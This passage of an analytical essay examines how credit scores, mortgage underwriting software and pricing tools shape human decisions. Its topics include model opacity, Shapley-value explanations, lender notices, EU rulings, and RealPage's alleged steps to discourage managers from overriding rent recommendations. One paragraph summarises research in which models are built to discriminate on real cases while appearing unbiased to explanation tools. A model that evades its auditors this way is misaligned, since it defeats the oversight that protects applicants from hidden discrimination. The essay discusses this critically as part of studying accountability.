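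Nobody in the collection wanted to abolish overrides. Longhofer gave the example of an applicant who had missed payments because of a medical problem and had since recovered. A score cannot reflect such facts, and he thought they were more common in the files of minority and lower-income applicants. If lenders stopped using judgment for fear of discriminating, these applicants would suffer most. He also worried that lenders might be too reluctant to reverse a model's result, because a review took effort and the companies that bought mortgages might not want a loan the model had rejected.

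A low override rate does not prove that a lender has stopped using discretion. Immergluck warned that a lender could leave discretionary decisions to outside brokers and record hardly any overrides itself.

Longhofer thought mortgage software sorted applications into yes, no and maybe, and people decided the maybes, as they always had, so "override" was the wrong word. With credit cards, by contrast, the score was often the only thing a lender considered.

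### A score for the buyers of loans

Fair Isaac's early scorecards were of little use to anyone but the lender that had ordered them. In the late 1970s the company began to build scores from the records of credit bureaus, which collect repayment histories from many lenders. In 1987 a competitor, Management Decision Systems, released the first widely sold bureau score, which predicted bankruptcy. Fair Isaac followed in 1989 with the general-purpose score that lenders came to call FICO, and by 1991 all three national bureaus offered it.

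The bureaus had been reluctant. According to Poon, Fair Isaac first persuaded big lenders, which were already its customers, and they told the bureaus they wanted the score. When one bureau, TRW, tried to back out of the deal, its clients threatened to leave. Fair Isaac also aligned the three versions of the score so that a given number meant the same risk at each bureau, which let lenders switch bureaus easily.

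A common score was especially useful to companies that bought loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac package many of the mortgages they buy into securities for investors. They never meet the borrowers, and they could not easily compare one loan officer's idea of a good risk with another's. Until the 1990s they relied on knock-out rules, such as a maximum ratio of loan to house value or of debt to income.

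Around the time FICO appeared, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were testing statistical models that gave a lot of weight to credit scores and less than before to the debt-to-income ratio. According to the Duke University history, the models predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters, as long as someone had entered the borrower's details correctly. In 1995 the two companies recommended FICO scores to mortgage lenders. By 1997 they were also distributing automated underwriting software, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector. An employee typed in the details of the loan, and the program recommended approval or rejection.

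Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended credit scores rather than requiring them, but they bought only loans that met their criteria, so a lender that needed to sell its mortgages could not easily ignore the recommendation. When Freddie Mac did accept a riskier loan, it gave the lender worse terms. In 2004 Fair Isaac estimated that more than 75% of new US mortgages involved a FICO score.

The software also changed what lenders knew about their borrowers. Hank Cunningham, who had run a mortgage bank in North Carolina, recalled that lenders started asking for fewer documents, collecting only what the program required. This made loans quicker, but it left less information for anyone who wanted to question a recommendation.

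### Better predictions or outside pressure

Rona-Tas doubts that lenders had good evidence of the scores' accuracy when they adopted them. Fair Isaac sold its scorecards mainly on the claim that they predicted better than people, and it had done most of the research itself. Two supporters of scoring, Chandler and Coffman, acknowledged in 1979 that nobody had published a direct comparison of scoring and human judgment in predicting creditworthiness. Experiments had mostly favored models over people, but nearly all of them were in other fields.

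Scores may have predicted well despite the lack of published evidence. A lender could compare its bad loans before and after it introduced a scorecard, although a change in the economy could distort the comparison. Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's tests are better evidence because they compared models with underwriters, and both companies stood to lose money if they chose badly. The Federal Reserve also found that people with lower scores default more often, which shows that scores predict default but not that they do so better than a good loan officer.

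Fairness is a weaker explanation. Scores exclude race and sex and leave a biased officer less discretion, but it is not clear that they led to more lending to the people officers had turned away. The Federal Reserve looked at household surveys from 1983 to 2004 and found that borrowing had risen in nearly every group, but that the differences between groups had changed little and some had widened.

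A particular score can also make the differences larger. In *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, Collins, Harvey and Nigro studied 2,266 applications for home improvement loans that one bank received in 1996, of which it refused 41.7%. They worked out whom the bank would have refused under other methods, setting the cut-offs for the two scores to keep the overall refusal rate the same. Then they compared applicants whose income was below the local median with the rest.

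| Basis for the decision | How much more often poorer applicants faced refusal |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau score alone | 11.4 percentage points |
| Model of judgmental lending | 13.0 points |
| The bank's actual decisions | 23.5 points |
| The bank's custom score alone | 30.8 points |

The bank's own score produced by far the largest gap, partly because it gave points for income and high credit limits. But the judgmental model was a statistical formula that included the bureau score, so its results are weak evidence of how a loan officer would have decided. The study also had no data on repayment. The bank's score may have screened out more of the poorer applicants because more of them would have defaulted.

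Finance companies and department stores were using scores before any federal law against credit discrimination existed, so the law cannot have started the change. Lower costs and fewer bad loans are more likely reasons. Mortgage lenders kept relying on judgment for about 20 years after the 1974 act, then switched within a few years once Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac backed scores. Rona-Tas finds it less obvious why mortgage lenders needed scores at all, since they can sell the house if the borrower defaults, and a fall in house prices is the greater danger.

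Pressure from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought loans from lenders, explains the rapid switch to scores in mortgage lending better than accuracy does. The explanation is incomplete, because general-purpose FICO scores did not exist until 1989, and several lenders soon noticed that the scores improved their own predictions. The pressure also rested partly on accuracy, since both buyers had tested their models before promoting them. Regulation B probably had its largest effect after lenders adopted scores, when it gave them a reason to discourage overrides, even by staff who knew something relevant that the score left out.

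## In what sense the models were opaque

Someone could usually work out why the scorecards and seat-allocation software of the 1980s and 1990s had refused a borrower or closed a fare class. People often describe such systems as black boxes that nobody fully understood, but that is mostly untrue of these. However, the person who could explain a decision was seldom the one who needed the explanation. A loan officer who wanted to override a score, for example, had to argue that it was wrong, which is hard to do without knowing why it was low.

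Opacity therefore depends on who is examining the model. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a firm or government hides how its model works. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or statistics even when they are free to look. The third is complexity, when even the builders cannot understand the model. One of Burrell's examples was a spam filter that assigned a weight to every word. Anyone could print the weights, but they were not the kind of reason a person would give for calling an email spam.

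In large firms, knowledge of the system is also divided. The vendor knows the formula, the analyst knows the local market, and the executive knows the firm's goals. Even if all three are experts and willing to talk, none of them can explain a particular decision alone. Publishing the code or offering a statistics course would not fix this.

### Scorecards and seat limits

A points scorecard is one of the easiest kinds of model to understand. Fair Isaac's clerks added up the points by hand, so they could see exactly where an applicant had lost points. Applicants could not see this because lenders kept the points secret. At first, lenders did so because people who knew which answers earned points could adjust their answers.

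Scores stayed secret even where that reason no longer applied. A bureau score depends on repayment records that the applicant cannot rewrite, yet most Americans had no way to see their own FICO score until 2001. The online lender E-Loan started showing customers their scores in 2000 but had to stop when its supplier cut it off. Fair Isaac now publishes approximate weights for five groups of factors, led by payment history at 35% and amounts owed at 30%. Borrowers can learn from these weights what matters in general, but they cannot use them to calculate a score.

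Even the maker of a scorecard understands it only partly. Fair Isaac could say that an applicant had lost 12 points for renting and show that renters in the sample had defaulted more often, but it could not tell from the statistics why.

Network seat allocation is different because its outputs depend on one another. In the earlier example of flights from Los Angeles to Dallas and on to Miami, suppose many passengers want the $300 connecting trip. If the bid price of a seat from Dallas to Miami is $70, a connecting passenger is worth $230 to the Dallas flight, so the airline will sell the last seat on that flight to a local passenger for $240. If forecast demand for the Miami flight then falls and the bid price drops to $50, a connecting passenger is worth $250 to the Dallas flight, so the software rejects the $240 fare.

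An analyst watching the Dallas flight would see its full fare close on a day when demand for Dallas had not changed. The cause was weaker demand for a different flight, which the analyst could discover by comparing the two sets of bid prices or by rerunning the optimizer with the old forecast. Engineers had written every step of the calculation, and an analyst could trace any single result. But the hub in the earlier example had 2,880 coach fares whose limits kept changing, so nobody had time to trace more than a few.

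Prices and credit decisions were even harder to explain because the relevant knowledge was divided. At the airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, one department could explain why a $250 fare existed and another could explain the demand forecast. A traveller who asked why the cheapest seat cost $250 that day would have needed answers from both departments and from someone who understood the heuristic that combined their work. Knowledge was similarly divided in mortgage lending, where the lender had met the borrower but Freddie Mac had the formula its software used.

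Several US agencies warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that developers, too, do not always understand where and how their customers will use a system, and may base its design on wrong assumptions about the procedures it replaces. They also wrote that the workings of many systems are unclear to most people and sometimes to the developer.

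### The Apple Card inquiry

Apple launched its credit card in 2019 with Goldman Sachs as the lender. That November, David Heinemeier Hansson, a software developer, complained on Twitter that Goldman had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. He wrote that Apple's customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. Other couples reported similar gaps.

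The New York State Department of Financial Services analyzed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state for its March 2021 *Report on Apple Card Investigation*. It compared results for men and women with similar credit characteristics and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. When the department asked about individual complaints, Goldman could identify the factors behind each decision, such as income, existing debt and missed payments. Someone who mostly uses a partner's card as an authorized user may have a much thinner credit record than the partner, though some spouses had assumed that sharing finances meant sharing a credit profile.

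So the model was opaque to customers and to the staff who answered their calls, but not to the bank. The department criticized this lack of transparency. It took an investigation by a regulator with the power to demand the data to get an answer. The inquiry was also fairly narrow. It tested whether Goldman had broken fair-lending law, and a lender can pass that test while setting credit limits badly.

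### Machine-learning credit models

The claim that nobody understands the model is most plausible for machine learning. Lenders have long been interested in AI. Barr (2025), in *AI and Central Banking*, recalls a 1997 Federal Reserve speech that discussed its use in loan underwriting. Models can now use more facts and combine them in more ways.

International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how an AI credit model might assess someone with no credit history. Software condenses a year of bank records into variables such as average income, how much it fluctuates, how often the account is overdrawn and how much is left each month after essential spending. The model compares this combination with those of past borrowers. A self-employed person with uneven income might look risky on a scorecard, but a machine-learning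 model could detect that people with uneven income and a cash reserve usually repay.

That flexibility both improves the predictions and makes the models opaque. On a simple scorecard, uneven income lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points. In a machine-learning model, the effect can depend on the person's savings, rent, job and anything else in the data. One common type of model adds up the results of hundreds or thousands of small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, built to correct the errors of the trees before it. An engineer can read any single tree, but with 2,500 variables there are about 3.1 million pairs that might interact, and many more groups of three.

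Lenders may not need to accept this much complexity. In 2018 Fair Isaac ran a competition to explain a black-box model of credit risk. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, and her teammates instead built a model people could follow, with small scorecards feeding into a larger one. Rudin and Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that it was about as accurate as the black boxes. The competition data had only 23 variables, so the result is weak evidence about models with thousands.

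Upstart, a US company that arranges loans for banks and other investors, uses such a model. The company says the model uses more than 2,500 variables and that around nine in ten of its loans go through without any human involvement on Upstart's side. In November 2025 Upstart told investors that the model had overreacted to economic signals during the third quarter, approving fewer applicants and setting higher interest rates than conditions warranted. The share of rate requests that turned into loans fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third. The company said it had adjusted the model to respond less sharply.

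A small overreaction can change many decisions. Suppose that worsening conditions justify cutting every applicant's odds of repayment by 10%, but the model cuts them by 25%. On the scale used earlier, scores should fall by 3 points, but the model lowers them by about 8. An applicant who would have scored 613 should now score 610 and still clear the cut-off of 608. The model gives a score of 605 instead, and the lender refuses the loan.

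The episode shows that a model can surprise its owner, but not that the owner couldn't understand it. Upstart noticed the problem within months and had an explanation for it. A simple formula that put too much weight on one economic index could have gone wrong in the same way. However, Upstart was explaining disappointing results to shareholders, and it was fairly convenient to blame an overcautious model that the company had already adjusted. The model's complexity probably made the error harder to predict, but no public evidence shows that it made the error hard to diagnose.

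### How lenders produce reasons for a denial

US lenders have to explain adverse credit decisions, whatever model they use. When a lender refuses credit, closes an account or changes its terms for the worse, it sends the customer an adverse action notice, as American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* explains. Regulation B requires the lender to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

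With a scorecard the lender has to decide what counts as losing points, since few applicants get the maximum on anything. The commentary offers two methods. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant scores 590 and the cut-off is 608:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
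|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 150 | 155 | 185 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 120 | 135 | 140 |
| Age of oldest account | 160 | 158 | 165 |
| Recent applications | 160 | 162 | 165 |
| Total | 590 | 610 | 655 |

If the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, the main problem is using too much of the credit limit, which lost the applicant 15 points. If it compares the applicant with everyone, the main problem is missed payments, which lost 35. Both methods are acceptable and both answers are correct, but the applicant sees only the notice and will not know which comparison the lender made.

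### Shapley values

A machine-learning model has no table of points, so lenders use attribution methods, which divide the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the applicant's characteristics. Many of these methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Lundberg and Lee unified several such methods in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

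The method starts from a reference applicant and switches the characteristics one at a time to those of the real applicant, noting how much the score moves at each step. Because the order can matter, it averages over every possible order. Suppose a model gives these scores:

| Card balances | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Regular | 630 |
| High | Regular | 620 |
| Moderate | Irregular | 630 |
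| High | Irregular | 590 |

The reference applicant has moderate balances and a regular income. The real applicant has high balances and an irregular income, and so scores 40 points lower. If the balances change first, the score falls by 10 points, then by another 30 when the income changes. If the income changes first, the score stays the same, then falls by 40 when the balances change. The average drop is 25 points for the balances and 15 for the income, which add up to the 40-point difference.

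The lender can now accurately list high balances and irregular income as its reasons. But an applicant who knew the numbers would reasonably conclude that a regular income would add 15 points and bring the score to 605, still below the cut-off of 608. A regular income would actually raise the score to 620, and the lender would approve the loan. The applicant loses the points because the two characteristics occur together, which a method that gives each characteristic its own share cannot show.

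Two characteristics give only four cases to check, but 20 give more than a million, so software has to approximate or exploit the structure of a particular type of model. It also needs a reference applicant and a way to handle characteristics that normally go together. Switching these characteristics separately can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old bank account, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model treats them.

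A model's builder can exploit that weakness to hide discrimination. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic cases but showed no bias on the artificial ones an explanation tool generates. The tools often failed to reveal the discrimination. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). For sufficiently flexible models, Shapley values and some similar methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would change if a characteristic changed.

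These results show what can go wrong, but ordinary credit models may have fewer of these problems. In 2022, FinRegLab, a research organization, and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools from seven companies on consumer credit models. Some reliably identified characteristics that mattered to a refusal, even for complex models, but quality varied and no tool was best for every purpose. Lenders therefore have good reason to test a tool on their own models before relying on it.

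Better attribution would still leave gaps in what applicants are told. The official commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so a notice may cite "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. An economic signal like the one behind Upstart's error is the same for everyone who applies that day, so comparing an applicant with the others would attribute none of the result to it. The person who fell from 613 to 605 would receive a list of real personal shortcomings that had all existed before the drop.

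### What the law asks for

European law now requires something closer to an explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result. The agency resisted, arguing in part that its method was a trade secret, and the case reached the EU court that had decided the SCHUFA case.

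In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a woman was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles a credit agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that an agency could instead tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. If an agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A country cannot make a blanket rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure.

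The judgment deals with both secrecy and lack of expertise, since publishing a formula that the customer cannot understand would end only the secrecy. The court's suggestion would also have helped the applicant in the Shapley example, who would have learned that a regular income was enough. It works less well with thousands of variables, because many changes could reverse a refusal and the agency chooses which to mention. A change that would have raised the score also does not necessarily make the person more likely to repay.

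In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons, so the duty does not depend on who runs the CFPB. Under President Biden, the bureau said lenders could not use AI to escape this duty, according to Fox Business' *Biden admin warns lenders there is ‘no special exemption’ for AI*. It also said a lender that picked the nearest item from the CFPB's sample checklist could break the law if the item was too vague or was not the real reason. In 2022 the bureau had cautioned that explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. This guidance interpreted the law and created no new duties.

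Regulation B lost its effects test in April 2026 but kept the duty to state reasons. ABA Banking Journal reports that in November 2026 the CFPB asked a federal court to dismiss the lawsuit against the change. Stated reasons are a poor substitute for the effects test because each notice describes one applicant, while the test compared groups. Lenders could send a thousand accurate notices without anyone seeing that most went to the same neighborhoods.

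By June 2026, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, which supervises national banks, were questioning banks more closely about AI, according to a Reuters report relayed by Sexton (2026) in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gave two speeches on AI that November, one about inequality and the other, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, about risks to the financial system. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns of AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists trading and cybersecurity among those risks.

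PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that rent and employment records can serve as proxies that make lending unfair. A lender could truthfully give "rental history" as its reason for denying credit without telling the applicant what else the record might stand in for. If the record came in a consumer report, the lender must also name the company that supplied it. The applicant then knows where to dispute a mistake, but not how much it affected the decision.

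## Who decides when a manager can override the software

A loan officer may have the right to overrule a credit score but rarely do so. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company but limited control over its board. The board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose. Firms that bought pricing or scoring software usually kept their formal authority, but their real authority depended on whether their staff had the time and knowledge to disagree with the software.

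### Why control follows information

Aghion and Tirole model a boss who can reject any project her subordinate proposes. Some of the possible projects would lose a lot of money, so a boss who knows nothing about them will not risk picking one herself. She can put effort into studying the options, or she can approve the proposal. Approving it makes sense if the subordinate knows more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

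A manager can defer to software as she would to a subordinate. Suppose the best price for a hotel room would earn $100, and the price the software recommends earns $80 on average. A manager who worked out the best price herself would gain $20. If that takes an hour and her hour is worth $30, she should accept the recommendation. Working out the price herself would pay only if the recommended price earned less than $70 on average.

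In the paper's notation, the gain from being informed is (1 − *αe*)*B*, where *B* is the profit from the best option, *e* is the chance that the subordinate has found something to recommend, and *α* is the share of *B* that the boss can expect from following the recommendation. In the example, *B* is $100, *e* is 1 and *α* is 0.8, so the gain from checking is $20. If better software raises *α* to 0.95, the gain falls to $5. A sensible manager therefore checks good software less than bad software, and so is less likely to catch the occasional recommendation that is badly wrong.

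Overload has the same effect. A boss with more subordinates can give less attention to each, and Aghion and Tirole show that she approves more proposals that are not the best for her. A boss who must decide before an opportunity expires will also make only a cursory check. Revenue management combines overload with urgency, because managers have thousands of prices to set for seats and rooms that soon become worthless.

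In the paper's model, a boss can also benefit from losing some control. Subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to look for good projects, so a boss who is too busy to interfere can end up with better proposals. The optimal policy in the model even involves giving managers more people than they can properly supervise. This argument is weaker as a case for deferring to software, because incentives don't affect how hard software searches, although a vendor might invest more in a product whose recommendations its customers follow.

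### Nine hotels

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) measured how managers respond to a pricing system they are free to ignore. An anonymous European company that sells such a system provided data from nine hotels, eight of them in resorts, over about 14 months. The data contain almost 6 million daily observations of recommended and actual prices and about 60,000 bookings.

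The hotels were family-run, with about 50 rooms each, and their managers spent only a small part of the week on pricing. But each room type had a separate price for every arrival date, which works out to roughly 1,500 prices per hotel per day in the data. A manager who spent an hour a day on pricing would have 2.4 seconds for each price.

The software bases its recommendations on information such as bookings, competitors' prices, the weather and local events. A manager who logs in sees the current price next to the recommended one. Accepting the recommendation takes one click, while setting a different price means opening another screen and typing it in. If the manager does nothing, the current price stays.

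Doing nothing was by far the most common choice. The recommendation for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the price only about once every 35 days. When they did change it, they mostly copied the software:

| | Main sample | All observations |
|---|---|---|
| Prices changed on a given day | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Changes that copied the recommendation exactly | 84% | 66.5% |
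| The same, when the recommendation had moved by over 10% | 95% | 86% |

The main sample includes only cases where the price initially matched the software's recommendation. This let the researchers isolate the response to new information, but it left out about two-thirds of the observations, including prices that managers had already set differently from the software. The 66.5% figure is therefore a better guide to how often managers copied the software overall.

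Both copying rates exclude the prices that managers left alone. On a given day, managers changed about 38 of every 1,000 prices in the main sample, copying the recommendation for about 32 and choosing their own price for about six. Many of the other 962 needed no change, but even when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, managers changed the price on only about one day in seven. The software had much more influence over the new price than over when managers set it.

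Managers copied large changes more often than small ones, which is odd because in Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss checks more carefully when more is at stake. Garcia and colleagues explain the hotel pattern by how busy the manager is. A manager might respond to a small gap between the two prices on a quiet day, when she has time to work out her own price. On a busy day, she responds only to large gaps and has time only to click on the software's price. Busy managers therefore account for a larger share of the responses to large changes, and they tend to copy.

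### Why the recommendations were exaggerated

When managers typed in their own price, they moved it by only about 0.72% on average for every 1% the recommendation had moved. Garcia and colleagues conclude that managers expected the software to overshoot, and estimate that it did, by a factor of about 1.2.

The vendor and the hotels both wanted the hotels to earn more. Although the hotels paid a fixed fee, the vendor advertised its customers' revenue gains to win new business. However, changing a price takes the manager's time but not the vendor's, so the vendor would like prices to change more often than the manager finds worthwhile. She is more likely to act when the recommended price is further from the current one.

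Suppose a room is priced at €100 and the software's best estimate of the right price is €110. If the software exaggerates the increase by a factor of 1.2, it recommends €112. A manager who accepts this sets the price €2 too high, while one who does nothing leaves it €10 too low. In the model, losses grow with the square of the error, so the €2 error causes 4% of the loss that the €10 one does. Exaggerating is worthwhile for the vendor if it prompts enough price changes that would not have happened otherwise. But it makes the price slightly worse when the manager would have accepted €110 anyway, which limits how much the vendor will exaggerate.

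The model assumes that managers know about the exaggeration and allow for it. A manager who sees €112 understands that the software's real estimate is €110. It is hard for the vendor to stop exaggerating, because if the software recommended €110, she would read it as about €108 and be less likely to act. Both sides would probably do better with accurate recommendations that managers believed, but managers would not believe the recommendations just because the vendor made them accurate.

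The 0.72 figure alone would suggest that recommendations are exaggerated by a factor of nearly 1.4. The estimate is lower because managers have the most reason to correct an exaggerated recommendation when they also have information that points the other way. The prices they enter on those occasions therefore follow the recommendation even less closely than the exaggeration alone would explain.

This evidence is indirect. The researchers had no access to the vendor's algorithm, and nobody observed the vendor adding 20% to its recommended changes. A manager who thought the recommendations were unreliable might also move the price only part of the way. The estimated factor was above 1 at each of the nine hotels, though its size varied widely. The results were broadly similar when the researchers dropped the assumption that the vendor chooses the exaggeration that suits it best. The managers'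 behavior alone therefore also suggested overshooting, but the vendor's motive remains an assumption.

### What full delegation might have gained

Garcia and colleagues then used their model to estimate what would happen if the software set the prices itself. Managers with recommendations reduced the losses from mispricing by only 1 to 3% relative to never changing prices, whereas full delegation would reduce them by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel.

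If a hotel lost €10,000 a year by never changing its prices, it would still lose about €9,700 to €9,900 under the existing arrangement and €6,400 to €9,600 under full delegation. The percentages are reductions in this loss, so 36% does not mean 36% more revenue or profit.

About 80% of the improvement came from changing prices more often. Another 10% came from removing the exaggeration, and the last 10% from processing information without effort. The improvement did not require the software to have more information than the managers. In the model, most of the variation in the best price comes from things only the manager could find out, such as the hotel's chef being away, but managers rarely had time to use this knowledge. Delegation helped least, by 4 to 9%, at the three hotels where this local knowledge mattered most.

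The case for delegation here depends on the number of decisions, as did American Airlines' case for DINAMO. The model implies that managers should keep control if they had enough information and could change prices easily.

None of the nine hotels tried full delegation during the study, so the 4 to 36% is a calculation rather than an experimental result. The best price can't be observed directly, so the researchers used managers' behavior to infer how far off prices were. A hotel that never changes its prices is also an easy benchmark to beat. The main comparison leaves out auto-accept within limits, a compromise that some vendors already offer. It could deliver much of the gain from speed while still letting the manager act on news about the chef.

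Garcia and colleagues suggest that hotels keep the manager in charge because people tolerate machine errors poorly, and because a recommendation system leaves the manager responsible for mistakes while the designer largely escapes liability. If so, a vendor can have good reason to leave formal authority with its customers even when they nearly always copy the prices it recommends.

### How RealPage allegedly encouraged acceptance

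RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, allegedly made ignoring the software the hardest option, whereas in the hotels it was the easiest. The allegation comes from *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (Department of Justice, 2025), an amended complaint by the federal government and ten states. The case was mainly about competing landlords sharing data through the software. RealPage has agreed to settle and says the agreement contains no findings or admissions of wrongdoing (Real Estate News, 2025).

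RealPage's two main products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, recommend a rent every day for each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in a building). According to the complaint, the property manager had until 9:30 each morning to accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or choose another. Either of the last two counted as a rejection. She could accept many recommendations at once, but had to reject them one by one and write a business reason for each.

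RealPage allegedly told managers that preferring a different price was not a good enough reason to override the software, and that they had to name something the model could not account for, such as nearby construction. If a building has 12 floor plans and each explanation takes five minutes, rejecting every recommended rent would take an hour, but accepting them all would take only a moment. A manager who thinks a rent is $10 too high might reasonably accept it.

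A property manager who wanted to override the software gave an explanation to a RealPage pricing adviser or, at some landlords, to an in-house manager whom RealPage had trained and certified. If the adviser disagreed, the dispute went to the landlord's regional manager, usually the property manager's boss. One customer complained that it was "almost like we made it hard to do anything but" accept the recommendation.

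These steps weakened the property manager's real authority, but it is less clear that they weakened the landlord's. The landlord held the formal authority and might well want its local staff to give reasons before cutting a rent. RealPage described its advisers as part of a system of "checks and balances", and the complaint itself reports that a client valued this as a way to stop managers acting on emotion. Lenders have also long asked for written reasons for overrides. Their own staff normally review those reasons, whereas many of the property managers' explanations went to the company that sold the recommendations.

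### Auto-accept

Both products could also apply recommendations without anyone's approval. By default, this auto-accept feature was limited to changes of 3% a day and 8% a week, though landlords could alter the limits or turn the feature off. For a $2,000 apartment, the defaults allowed changes of up to $60 a day and $160 a week.

A setting called partial auto-accept applied as much of a larger change as the limits allowed. If the software recommended raising a $2,000 rent by 5%, the rent could go up by 3% without the landlord's approval. The limits restricted how fast rents could move, but not how far. Four weekly increases of 8% would take the rent to about $2,720. That is an extreme case, but a landlord who looked only at the size of each increase could miss the total.

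The complaint alleges that RealPage instructed staff, in internal guidance, to confirm that auto-accept was on when a new client joined. If the client did not want it, advisers were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%. At 0% the software can't change any rent by itself, so the client gives up no authority at first. The alleged purpose was to shift the next conversation from whether to use the feature to how wide the limits should be. Training material described building enough trust that clients would eventually accept very wide limits.

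Persuading customers to use a feature is ordinary salesmanship, and a landlord who has watched the software do well for a year has a decent reason to widen the limits. But that good record may come from a period when staff were still checking the recommendations. Looking at the recommendations that staff refused, and whether they were right to refuse them, would be more informative.

### What the acceptance rates show

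Landlords often did not accept RealPage's rent recommendations. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. According to the complaint, the average acceptance rate for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023 was between 40 and 50%. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

The first figure is hard to square with the idea that landlords approved everything automatically. But it treats small adjustments as complete rejections. The government prefers the 85%, which has the opposite problem, because rents do not normally move much from one day to the next. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000 and the software recommends $2,060:

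| What the manager does | Final rent | Gap from the recommendation | RealPage's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | $2,060 | 0% | accepted |
| Goes half way | $2,030 | 1.5% | not accepted |
| Keeps yesterday's rent | $2,000 | 2.9% | not accepted |
| Cuts the rent by 2% | $1,960 | 4.9% | not accepted |

All four rents are within 5% of the recommendation, including the one that moved in the opposite direction. The second manager clearly took some notice of the software, but RealPage's measure counts her the same as the fourth. Interpreting the 85% requires knowing how many rents would have been that close if managers had ignored the software, which the complaint does not report.

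The complaint gives two reasons why the acceptance rate may understate the software's influence. Yesterday's $2,000 may itself be the result of recommendations that the landlord accepted earlier, so a manager who keeps it is not starting from an independent price. And even when a manager overrides the recommended rent for a floor plan, the software still adjusts the manager's figure for each apartment and length of lease. For example, it might raise the rent on a 12-month lease if too many leases would otherwise end in the same month.

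A high acceptance rate would not prove that the software controls prices. Software that learned to recommend whatever managers were going to charge anyway would have a perfect acceptance rate and no real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring a subordinate's authority by how often the boss overrules him, but they warn that a subordinate may hold back proposals he expects the boss to reject. Similarly, a property manager who expects to lose an argument with the adviser may not start one, and she would then be counted as agreeing.

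The hotel data are better for measuring the software's influence because they show how much a price changed when the recommendation changed. The public figures for RealPage show only that landlords' staff regularly changed the recommended rents, usually by small amounts. It is unclear how different the rents would have been without the software.

The settlement in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would bar RealPage from discouraging overrides and require landlords to set their own auto-accept limits. Landlords could still record their staff's reasons for overriding the software.

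### When the score counts as the decision

Aghion and Tirole noted in 1997 that legal specialists were increasingly interested in making liability depend on real authority. The EU court's SCHUFA ruling applies a similar idea to credit scores. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, the credit agency, what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors it used and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

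The argument that the lender made the decision was accurate, but only about formal authority. EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the restriction would not cover SCHUFA's calculation. The CJEU avoided that result by treating the score as the decision.

Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which knows how the score was calculated. The court was worried that responsibility would otherwise be lost between the two firms. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of an automated decision, since it would not have made one, and the bank might have to but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

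The ruling also means that an agency may produce such a score only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption applied. That court already had serious doubts about the exemption, partly because the German statute regulated how firms use scores, not how agencies produce them.

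The ruling applies when a lender "draws strongly" on the score, but it does not give a percentage for "strongly." The German court's finding that the bank nearly always refused low scorers has some of the same ambiguity as RealPage's 85%. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because its staff never look beyond the score, or because they read each file carefully and find the same missed payments that lowered it.

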